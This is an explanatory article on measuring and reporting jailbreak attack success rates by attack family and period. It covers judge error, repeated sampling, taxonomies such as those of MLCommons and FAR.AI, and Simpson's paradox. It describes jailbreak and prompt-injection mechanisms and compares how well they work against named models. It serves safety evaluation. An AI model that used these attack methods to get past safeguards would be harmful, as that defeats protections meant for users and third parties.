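# Reporting jailbreak results by attack family and period

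## What an attack success rate measures

Jailbreaking means getting an AI system to produce output that its developer has tried to prevent. Developers train AI models to refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons and similar harms, and many add filters that screen what users send and what the model returns. Researchers test these defences by attacking them, and usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Readers use this rate to rank models, check whether a new defence helped, or decide which attack is the most dangerous. One proposed reform is to report the rate separately for each kind of attack and for each period in which the attacks appeared. The effect of this reform would depend on what the single rate measures, which varies between publications even though they use the same name for it.

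Suppose a company builds an email assistant on a language model, and a user asks it to write a message that impersonates a bank and collects passwords. The assistant refuses this base request, which is the harmful request in plain form. The user then recasts the request as role-play, and the assistant writes the message. The recast version is a jailbreak, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines as an attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on its output.

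Prompt injection is a related attack on the instructions the assistant follows. In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the company's standing instructions, called the system prompt. In an indirect one, a stranger sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant reads them while summarising the inbox and forwards private messages to the stranger. NIST notes that the attacker in an indirect injection is a third party, and the person harmed is often the user.

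Every attack tests a target system, which is the model together with its system prompt, filters and settings. A judge, far more often another model than a person, reads each response and decides whether the attacker got what the base request asked for. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the judge decides the attacker did.

That definition doesn't specify the denominator. If testers try each of 100 base requests five times and 40 of the 500 attempts succeed, the rate is 8% of attempts. If those 40 successes fall on 30 different requests, the rate is 30% of requests. Published rates mostly count requests, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, although the term "attack success rate" suggests a count of attacks.

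### Every aggregate has weights

Testers rarely rely on one attack. They try role-play, encodings, translation into uncommon languages and much else, and attacks that work by the same mechanism make up an attack family. Let a test contain N attempts, of which n_f come from family f, and let s_f of those succeed. The aggregate rate, A, is total successes over total attempts, and a line of algebra rearranges it:

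A = Σ s_f / N = Σ (n_f / N) × (s_f / n_f) = Σ w_f × p_f

Here p_f is the success rate of family f and w_f is its share of the attempts. The aggregate is the average of the family rates, weighted by these shares. The weights can arise without anyone choosing them. If a team collects 80 role-play attacks and 20 encoding attacks because role-play attacks were easier to find, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If role-play succeeds 5% of the time and encoding 40%, the aggregate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. With 20 role-play attacks and 80 encoding attacks, the same system scores 33%.

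Averaging the family rates without pooling attempts still depends on a choice of weights. Each family counts equally, so splitting one family into two doubles its influence. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, for example, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three open-weight models and found a mean success rate of 68.3% under one judge. Adding a ninth row to the average, for base requests sent with no attack, lowered the mean to 62.1%, even though the models and their responses were the same in both calculations.

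A tester can also combine attacks by counting a request as broken if at least one attack in the collection works on it. The resulting rate is not a weighted average of the separate rates, and it can exceed all of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested three versions of an attack in which a second model keeps revising the request after reading the target's replies. Against the open model Mistral-7B, the three versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. Together they broke 88%, because they did not all succeed on the same requests. The combined rate is useful to a defender who expects attackers to try everything.

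### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft use statistics and measurement theory from the social sciences to explain when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They start with a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, the difference is evidence for the new treatment only if both numbers estimate the same thing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would not show which drug is better, however many patients took part.

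For a jailbreak test, a threat model fixes what the rate estimates. It has three components:

- the success criterion, an exact standard for which responses count as prohibited;
- a distribution of base requests, meaning the population of harmful requests from which the test set is supposed to be a sample;
- the conditions of attack, which cover what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and what resources are available.

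These conditions, together with a rule for combining results across attempts, define a probability of success that exists whether or not anyone measures it. The published rate estimates that probability using a finite list of requests and an imperfect judge. On this account, two rates are comparable when the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and when each rate validly measures its own probability. The mix of attack families fits naturally among the conditions that define the probability, so two aggregates with different mixes estimate different quantities, even if the testers used the same requests and the same judge.

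The list of requests alone can make a high attack success rate weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests that Junjie Chu and co-authors had written in 2024 to compare 17 jailbreak methods. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category of political activities, the original study had reported success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

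Their argument concerns rates that people compare. Much adversarial testing only looks for examples of failure, and in that testing a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate.

### How many tries

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. If a given request succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

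1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, this gives 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392.

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and co-authors reported that their method, which leaves the request alone and varies the settings under which the model generates text, succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat. A rival method, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the experimenters drew eight responses under each of 49 settings for the first method, 392 in all, and scored the most promising one, but drew only one response for the second. The first method may still be better, but the two figures aren't enough to show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a closer comparison would score the second method on the best of 392 of the character strings it generates while producing its final one.

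If repeated tries raise the success rate of any attack, they should also raise that of plain requests with no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output unusually random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the 2024 comparison had scored 88% on that model, under a different judge, and most had scored below 60%. The 83% figure is dated, since it comes from a small 2023 model, and it deserves even less weight because the paper disputes the harmfulness of those 160 requests. The effect also appears with more plainly harmful requests. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 of those to the same model once each, none succeeded. After 100 tries each, at an ordinary default setting, a model judge found at least one success for half of them, and a rough manual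 check found 42%.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and an average over requests can behave quite differently. Suppose the average one-try rate is 20%. If every request has a 20% chance, 49 tries will break practically all of them, but if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, 49 tries will still break only a fifth. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2, where the one-try rate stayed near 20% under most settings while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the output became more random. More requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is enough over 49 tries.

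The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One makes random changes to the letters of a request, and the other uses a model trained to write adversarial endings. The random changes did worse on a single try but had overtaken the trained model by 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, the success rates were about 93% for the random changes and 75% for the trained model.

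The same pattern appears in a developer's own figures for prompt injection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat reported from the safety documentation that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others, or repeated attempts must have tended to fail together.

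*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all K attempts succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, a request tried ten times is almost certain to count as broken when one success is enough, but has about a 35% chance when all ten must succeed. Either result could be published as the attack success rate.

### What the judge gets wrong

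The simplest judges search a response for stock phrases of refusal and record a success if they find none. Nguyen and colleagues used this method to score attacks that translate the request into a less widely used language, and got a success rate of 96.0%. When a language model scored the attacks using a written guide, the rate was 2.7%. The rates differed partly because one target model had only translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 final responses. The gap between judges comes partly from different success criteria and partly from error, and we can't tell from the rates alone how much each contributes.

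More careful automated judges make subtler mistakes. They may accept an answer that has numbered steps and a confident tone but contains nothing usable. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge that breaks each request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched human ones on 98.5% of 400 test cases. Under this judge, the success rate of one well-known attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, fell from 93% to 69%.

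Chouldechova and colleagues write the effect of judge error as a formula. Let *a* be the true success rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Then, on average,

measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

They apply it to two equally safe systems, each with a true rate of 0.50, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. One system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. This would happen if the judge caught 90% of real successes and wrongly flagged 30% of failures on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the different mistakes the judge makes on each system's style of response. Something similar has happened in practice. The developers of one attack found that both of their judges often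 marked a type of harmless response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely saw with other models.

Subtracting FPR from the measured rate and dividing the result by TPR minus FPR recovers the true rate, which is 0.50 for both systems. Estimating TPR and FPR requires people to label a sample of responses by hand, and for more than one kind of response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of four automated judges against 6,642 human labels, in which accuracy varied with the attack and the target model and was on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard to judge because it contained only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the four judges would probably do better on ordinary output. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which works by drawing a great many samples, fell to the lowest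 after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that humans confirmed.

Making many attempts per request can inflate the attack success rate because false positives accumulate just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate, given 50 independent chances per request, will mark about 39.5% of requests as jailbroken when none of them is. Reporting results by attack family does not correct this error, but it does show which families' rates the error would distort most, provided each family's number of attempts appears next to its rate.

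### A table beside the number, or in place of it

Maple and colleagues call the single reported rate "not wrong, but incomplete" and want researchers to publish a rate for every version of an attack they tested. The proposal to report by family and period applies the same idea to the whole collection of attacks. It uses a table with a row for each attack family and a column for each vintage, the period in which an attack first became public or was first built. Each cell gives the success rate for one family and vintage. Some versions of the proposal would print an overall figure beside the table, and others would leave it out.

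## Attack families and how much their success rates differ

Reporting jailbreak results by attack family requires deciding which attacks belong together. Most researchers recognise a few broad families, such as role-play and encoding, but they draw the boundaries in different places and often pick only one or two attacks to represent a whole family. Published success rates differ a great deal between families, but the choice of attacks and the judge also affect these rates, so it is hard to establish how much of the difference comes from the families themselves.

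### What makes a good family

A family's success rate is most useful when it helps a reader predict how an untested attack from that family would do. This requires the attacks in a family to succeed at similar rates. If one role-play attack works 60% of the time and another never works, the 30% average describes neither. Two people working separately should also put the same attack in the same family. Each family's definition has to stay fixed as new attacks appear, or a rate could change from one year to the next only because someone relabelled the attacks.

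MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, published its rules for defining families in February 2026. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, cover attacks in which the user sends one message and gets one reply. They set six requirements:

- include only attacks that work through the prompt, and leave out tampering with training data or servers;
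- sort by mechanism, meaning how the prompt gets past the safeguards, and not by the harm it asks for;
- put each attack in exactly one category;
- use a single criterion wherever a category splits into smaller ones;
- define each category by attacks that a tester can actually run;
- cover all the major mechanisms.

Sorting by harm would put an encoded request for malware and a role-play request for malware in the same row. A developer who saw a high success rate in that row could not tell whether to work on encodings or on role-play. The other rules mostly keep the labels consistent. None of the six rules requires the attacks in a category to have similar success rates, so a category can meet all of them and still have an average that predicts very little.

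### Three ways to draw the lines

The MLCommons scheme has four families, each with two categories, and 17 narrower mechanisms below them, called leaves. The families are:

- perturbation, which changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning, either for one prompt or in a form that the attacker can reuse;
- encoding abuse, which puts the request into a code or unusual characters, or wraps it in a structured data format;
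- overt carriers, which openly tell the model to drop its rules, or give it a role or template to follow;
- composition and ordering, which surrounds the request with innocent-looking context, or splits it into fragments for the model to assemble.

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, describes each attack as a combination of building blocks instead of giving it a single label. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 67 blocks of four kinds. The 23 core strategies carry the harmful request. The 21 augmentations, such as a persona or an appeal to false authority, strengthen an attack but don't contain the request. The 17 transforms change the form of the text or turn it into an image, and the 6 follow-ups are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply. A complete attack, called a variant, has one core strategy, any set of augmentations,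 at most one transform and an optional follow-up. The augmentations alone can be combined in about two million (2²¹) ways, and FAR.AI counts more than 10⁸ possible variants after ruling out invalid combinations.

With that many variants, FAR.AI measures what each block contributes:

lift of a block = success rate of variants that include it − success rate of variants that do not

It calculates the lift from a random sample of variants. Since the sampling picks blocks independently, the variants with a given block and those without it should be similar on average in every other respect. The lift is also an average over everything the block was combined with, so a block that helps one core strategy and hurts another could have a lift of zero.

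A third approach sorts attacks by how the attacker produces them. The 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreak methods discussed above used six such categories. Five cover prompts that are written by hand, made by obfuscating a request, found by heuristic search, developed using feedback on earlier attempts, or generated by a model fine-tuned to write attacks. The sixth covers attacks that leave the prompt alone and change the target's text-generation settings. This scheme helps show the attacker's skills, costs and access, which the wording of a prompt may not reveal.

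Suppose an attacker sets a harmful request inside a role-play, translates it into another language and wraps the result in a data format. The MLCommons rules require one label for this attack, based on its dominant mechanism, and role-play and data formats are in different families. A tester could look for the dominant mechanism by removing one layer at a time and seeing which removal weakens the attack most. But the answer might depend on the target. Translation could contribute most against a system whose filter handles only English well, and role-play could contribute most against another. The label would then depend on the target as well as the prompt, although the taxonomy is supposed to go by the prompt alone. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out prompts in which no mechanism clearly dominates. That is a large omission if Timm and colleagues are right that attackers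 usually combine several techniques and that combining them often makes an attack stronger.

FAR.AI's catalogue has blocks for role-play, translation and structured data, so it can describe every layer of an attack that combines all three. Each variant in its tests has one core strategy and at most one transform, so the tests would include this combination only if no two layers fill the same slot. Reporting every layer would count the attack in three rows of a table, but an aggregate rate is a weighted average of family rates only when each attempt belongs to exactly one family.

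Testers who sort attacks by how they were produced can't classify one from the prompt's text alone. The same prompt counts as a human-written attack if a person composed it, and as a feedback attack if a second model found it by trial and error. A tester who ran the attack knows how the prompt was produced, but a company that finds it in its logs may not.

Mechanism seems the best basis for the rows, because each attack can have one label and the label relates to a defence. Beside that label, testers could record the attack's other layers and how it was produced, so that readers could regroup the results.

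Other schemes divide the attacks differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), based on a structured challenge in which people tried to break models, sorts attacks into seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. Shvets (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew on 932 studies to build a 24-cell grid that classifies attacks by target and technique. Three of the main public benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most a quarter of the grid, and no two cover the same cell. Tables of each benchmark's results by family would therefore have no rows in common.

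### How far apart the rates are

MLCommons published results under its own scheme in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used 264 base requests, 24 in each of 11 areas of harm such as violent crime and privacy, and sent each request both plain and rewritten by 12 attacks. They left one attack out of the results because their judge could not score it reliably.

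Plain requests drew an unsafe response 11.08% of the time, and attacks raised the average to 18.65%. Role-play and templates had the highest rate of any category, at 35.7%, nearly 25 percentage points above plain requests. Wrappers and data formats followed at 32.8%. Encodings, direct commands to drop the rules and both kinds of perturbation had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, only about one to four points above plain requests.

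The differences in success rates also depend on how finely a tester groups the attacks. Wrappers and encodings both belong to the encoding abuse family, while role-play and direct commands are both overt carriers. Averaging the two categories in each family gives about 22–24% for encoding abuse and 24–25% for overt carriers, so the families look almost equal, although each contains one strong category and one that barely works. A four-row table of family averages would have hidden most of the variation the benchmark found.

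The 11 scored attacks cover seven categories, so the rate for a typical category is based on only one or two attacks. MLCommons also tried several settings of each attack on separate requests and kept the settings that worked best across three trial models. The 35.7% rate for role-play therefore comes from a few attacks at favourable settings, and an ordinary role-play attack may succeed much less often.

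A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a defence worked. A model that can't decode an encoded request will give a harmless answer anyway. Maple, Yucel and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the low rates for encoded attacks. If so, a more capable model could be more vulnerable to these attacks than a weaker one, unless its safety training covers them.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found a different pattern in Anthropic's models. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. Its attack families differ mainly in how the attacks are produced. In tree search, an attacking model tries several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. In iterative rewriting, it revises the request after each refusal. In persuasion, it recasts the request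 once, for instance by appealing to authority, without seeing a reply. Fixed obfuscation applies one of six ready-made changes, including codes and well-known role-play templates. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response as harmful.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
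| Iterative rewriting (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Role-play templates fall within the weakest family here but the strongest category in the MLCommons results. Much of this difference probably comes from the targets, since Anthropic's models are among the most heavily defended and the templates in Franco's study are widely known. The labels differ too, because this study also classes some role-play under persuasion. A success rate for "role-play" in one study therefore may not hold in another.

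The way attempts are counted makes fixed obfuscation look weaker than it is. Each of the six changes counts as a separate attempt, while a whole tree search counts as one, however many messages it sends. The 80 successes against Opus 4.8 came from 46,956 attempts on 7,826 requests. If each success was on a different request, fixed obfuscation worked on about 1.0% of requests, which is six times the published rate but still far below the 8.5% for tree search.

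The breakdown by family is most informative when comparing models. Franco pools tree search and persuasion, the only families run in full on all three models, and finds a success rate of 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Tree search has almost the same success rate against both, so persuasion accounts for about 95% of the gap. A developer who saw only the pooled rates would know that Fable 5.1 did worse, but not that the difference came almost entirely from persuasion.

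The size of the persuasion problem is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. Franco argues that a better attacker should raise the success rates of all families about equally, whereas persuasion rose much more than tree search between the two models. But persuasion may depend more on the attacker's writing skill than tree search does, because it gets only one attempt, while tree search can discard its failures. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the rise came from the change of attacker.

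The study also calculates success rates among only the attempts that drew a reply, to separate refusing to reply from resisting an attack. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the pooled attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from not replying. Persuasion's success rates still differed widely, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8 and 0.7% on Fable 5. An empty response stops the attacker, so the rates across all attempts remain the right measure of how often attacks succeed. The rates among answered attempts help explain which part of the defence stopped the attacks.

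The ranking of families also depends on the subject of the request. Against Opus 4.8, tree search had a slightly higher overall success rate than iterative rewriting, but on cybersecurity requests, iterative rewriting succeeded 18.5% of the time and tree search 11.4%. Two testers could rank these families differently just because one included more cybersecurity requests.

### How much attacks vary within a family

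Even a single named attack usually has settings, such as a choice of template or a number of rounds, and its success rate can change a lot with them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, whose objection to reporting one setting came up earlier, propose two measures of this. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the average:

VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

This measure is 0 if every setting works equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the combined rate described earlier, the share of base requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

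They applied both metrics to two attacks, using 100 base requests and small open-weight models. One was the iterative rewriting attack from the earlier example, tested in nine settings (three templates, each with one to three rounds). On Mistral-7B, the best setting reached 69% and the mean was 39.7%, so the VSM was (69 − 39.7) / 69, or 0.425. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best was 75% and the mean was 51.6%, so the VSM was 0.312. Union Coverage for the three templates at full length was 93% on Qwen3-0.6B and 88% on Mistral-7B.

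The other attack uses examples to teach the model an invented alphabet, then sends the request in that alphabet. The researchers tried 36 settings, varying the number of examples and how many letters the alphabet changed.

| Target model | Best setting | Mean of 36 settings | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
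| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, a researcher could honestly report a success rate of 81% for this attack in its strongest setting or 16% in a typical one. Either figure could then be cited as the rate for encoding attacks in general.

VSM has its own weakness, because the mean depends on which settings the tester includes. The best setting on Mistral-7B left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request arrived in ordinary English after the lesson. Most of the other settings made the model read a new alphabet, which small models do badly. For the six settings that left every letter unchanged, the mean is 65.7% and the VSM falls from 0.80 to 0.19. The VSM falls because the calculation leaves out 30 settings that mostly fail, not because the attack is more consistent.

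Union Coverage also grows as testers add settings, partly because each setting gives the attacker another try. The experiment made one attempt per setting, so the alphabet attack had 36 chances at each request. Repeating the best setting 36 times would probably also have broken more than 81% of requests. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the rise to 100% came from varying the settings rather than from making more attempts.

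FAR.AI's results show how much the choice of attacks can matter on current models. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random variants and 500 that an experienced tester had put together, with both sets spread about evenly over the 23 core strategies. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

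Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random variants (6.3%) were universal, compared with 385 of the tester's 500 (77%). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. A table organised by core strategy would show a similar mix of strategies in both sets but far higher success for the tester's. The tester had consistently added the augmentations and follow-ups that tend to work and left out those that don't. No variant in either set was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two best-defended models.

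The effect of a single block also varies. Some blocks raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, but others raised them only for some combinations of model and domain, and barely changed or lowered them for the rest. Reports of a family's success rate need to include at least the number of attacks tested, how the tester chose them and the range of their individual rates. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a high rate is typical of the family or comes from one unusually good attack.

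### Rankings that change with the scoring

Changing the judge can move an attack family from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks with the refusal-phrase search and the language model described earlier, and also with a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The rates below are for four of these attacks, averaged over three small models.

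| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less widely used language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Iterative rewriting | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under the refusal phrases and the classifier, but the lowest under the language model, where persuasion had the highest. Strictness alone doesn't explain this, because the language model gave lower rates than the classifier for translation and higher rates for persuasion and fiction. The judges depend on different features of a response, and those features tend to vary by attack family.

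In this study too, the ranking of two attacks reversed when the number of tries changed. On one model, Vicuna-7B, nested fiction succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, while an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 answers. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five answers, nested fiction rose to 66% and rephrasing fell to 16%. They also cut the rephrasing attack from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

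These experiments used small models and 50 requests, and the researchers didn't check the judges against independent human labels or repeat the full benchmark. The size of the swings may not carry over to current systems, but Franco's data on Anthropic's models contain a similar reversal. In Franco's study, a fast scoring model flagged possible successes, and the panel of five judges then reviewed them. Against Opus 4.8, the panel upheld 54.4% of the flagged successes from tree search but only 15.5% of those from iterative rewriting. Dividing the confirmed successes by these shares shows that, without the panel, the study would have reported success rates of about 49% for iterative rewriting and 16% for tree search. After the review, the rates were 7.7% for iterative rewriting and 8.5% for tree search. The order also reversed for Fable 5, where the rate for iterative rewriting fell from 16%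 to 4.7% and the rate for tree search fell from 8% to 5.0%.

Iterative rewriting may have produced more false alarms because it could make up to 12 revisions in each of eight parallel attempts, and it stopped once the scoring model reported a success. The scoring model therefore had many chances to make a mistake on each request. Franco also ran this attack on only some of the subject areas, which could have contributed to the difference. The panel saw only the responses that the scoring model had flagged, so it could not recover successes that the scoring model had missed, and the share missed may differ between families.

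### Judge errors in the MLCommons results

The MLCommons rates come from an automated judge with high known error rates. To check it, people labelled 859 responses to jailbreak attacks. The judge marked 16.4% of the harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. Errors this large could account for much of the gap between role-play and the weakest categories, which scored more than 20 points lower.

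However, the judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than the 37.9% it flagged in the labelled set. With a false positive rate of 37.9%, by the judge-error formula given earlier, a system that never produced a harmful response would still score 37.9%, and real successes would raise the score. But the average score under attack was 18.65%, and role-play, the highest category, scored only 35.7%.

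The published rates also limit how high that share could be. As long as a judge flags harmful responses more often than safe ones, its measured rate can't be lower than its false positive rate. The false positive rate was therefore at most 35.7% for role-play and 12.0% for the lowest-scoring category. For plain requests about violent crime, it was at most 1.56%. The rate evidently depends on the kind of response. Clear refusals are easy to recognise as safe, and the labelled set probably contained fewer of them than the benchmark did.

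The published rates and the ceilings above are consistent with either a large difference in true success rate between role-play and the lowest category or no difference at all. Suppose the judge catches 83.6% of harmful responses in every category, as it did in the labelled set. If it also flags 10% of safe responses in every category, the corrected success rates are about 35% for role-play and 3% for the lowest category, a wider gap than the published one. If it instead flags 30% of safe responses to role-play and 4% of those in the lowest category, both categories have a true success rate of 10%, and the judge's errors produce the whole published gap.

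Equal success rates are an extreme case, but the error could well run in that direction. A harmless story told in character looks more like a harmful answer than a short refusal does, so the judge may overcount successful role-play attacks. It could undercount successful encoding attacks if it fails to read harmful replies that are themselves in code. In February, MLCommons warned that a judge's overall accuracy can hide blind spots and recommended checking each family separately. The October results, however, give only one pair of error rates for the whole labelled set.

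MLCommons could correct each category's rate separately if it knew the error rates for each category, but measuring them would take more labels. To estimate a false positive rate of around 15% to within five points, with 95% confidence, people would need to label about 200 safe responses. Seven categories would need about 1,400, compared with the 859 safe and unsafe responses that MLCommons had in total.

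A more accurate judge reduces this problem but does not remove it. Timm and colleagues checked theirs against 600 human labels and found that it counted 2.3% of unsuccessful attacks as successes, which adds at most about two points to a success rate. But the judge also missed 23.6% of real successes, and the share it missed varied from about 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. If the share missed varied as much between attack families as it did between those subjects, two families that both truly succeeded 40% of the time would score about 35% and 27%. An eight-point gap measured by such a judge would therefore not be enough to show that one family is more effective than the other.

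## How an aggregate rate can reverse a comparison (Simpson's paradox)

Even with a perfect judge, aggregate attack success rates can rank two systems in the wrong order if the systems faced different mixes of attacks. One system can be safer against every attack family and still have the higher attack success rate overall. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which splitting a population into groups makes an association between two variables appear, disappear or reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the idea to papers by the statisticians Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, and the name to Edward Simpson's 1951 paper.

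*Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) retells a well-known case from a 1986 comparison of two kidney stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery worked for 93% of patients with small stones and 73% of those with large ones, while a less invasive procedure worked for 87% and 69%. Surgery did better in both groups, yet the less invasive procedure had the higher success rate overall, 83% against 78%. Small stones are easier to treat, and they made up 270 of the 350 cases for the less invasive procedure but only 87 of the 350 for surgery.

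The same thing can happen in a jailbreak test, where a lower success rate means a safer system. Suppose testers use static attacks, which they fix in advance, and adaptive attacks, which they revise based on the target's answers or defences. System A faces mostly static attacks and System B mostly adaptive ones.

| | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 18 of 900 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |
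| System B | 1 of 100 (1%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) |

B is safer against both kinds of attack, but its aggregate rate is almost four times A's. A buyer who saw only the last column would choose A. Averaging the two family rates with equal weights gives 16% for A and 10.5% for B, so B again looks safer.

### When a reversal is impossible

Equal weights aren't special here. Any single set of weights would put B ahead, provided that both systems get the same one. If w_f is the share of family f in both tests, and p_f(A) and p_f(B) are the two systems' success rates for that family, then

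rate(A) − rate(B) = Σ w_f × [p_f(A) − p_f(B)]

The weights are shares, so none is negative. If B has the lower success rate in every family, every bracket is positive and so is the sum. Two systems tested on the same attacks in the same proportions therefore cannot show the reversal. The totals can differ, since 900 static and 100 adaptive attacks are in the same proportions as 90 and 10.

When the proportions differ, the gap between the aggregates has two parts:

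rate(B) − rate(A) = Σ w_f(B) × [p_f(B) − p_f(A)] + Σ [w_f(B) − w_f(A)] × p_f(A)

The first sum compares the systems' success rates on B's mix of attacks, and the second measures the effect of giving B a different mix from A. In the example, the first sum is −9.1 percentage points, because B is safer, and the second is +22.4 points, because B faced many more adaptive attacks. Together they add up to the published gap of 13.3 points. The split depends on which system's mix the first sum uses. If the first sum uses A's mix and the second uses B's success rates, the two parts are −1.9 and +15.2 points.

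The comparison can reverse even when the mixes are less lopsided than 900 to 100. If A's test stays at 10% adaptive attacks, B looks worse once adaptive attacks make up more than 20% of its test.

A reversal requires both different proportions of attack families and overlap between the two systems' ranges of family rates. B's rate for adaptive attacks (20%) is above A's rate for static ones (2%), so B's aggregate rate can exceed A's if B faces enough adaptive attacks and A enough static ones. If B's highest family rate were below A's lowest, no mix could cause a reversal. Each system's success rate must therefore differ between families, which Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) prove for two groups in *Simpson's Paradox*. With two families, the one that succeeds more often must also make up a larger share of the attacks on the safer system than of those on the other.

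According to simulations cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a randomly generated table has at most a 3% chance of showing a reversal. The chance is probably higher in jailbreak tests, where the mix of attacks isn't random. When simple attacks fail on a system, testers have a reason to spend more of their time on adaptive ones, so the safer system tends to get the harder mix, which a reversal requires.

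The guarantee for equal proportions holds only if both systems face the same attacks. Matching the share of each family is not enough, because each cell of a family table is itself an aggregate, and one system may face stronger attacks within each family. For example, FAR.AI's random and hand-built sets of attacks had similar shares of each core strategy but very different success rates against Grok 4.5. If one system were tested on the random set and another on the hand-built set, their ranking could reverse within every row.

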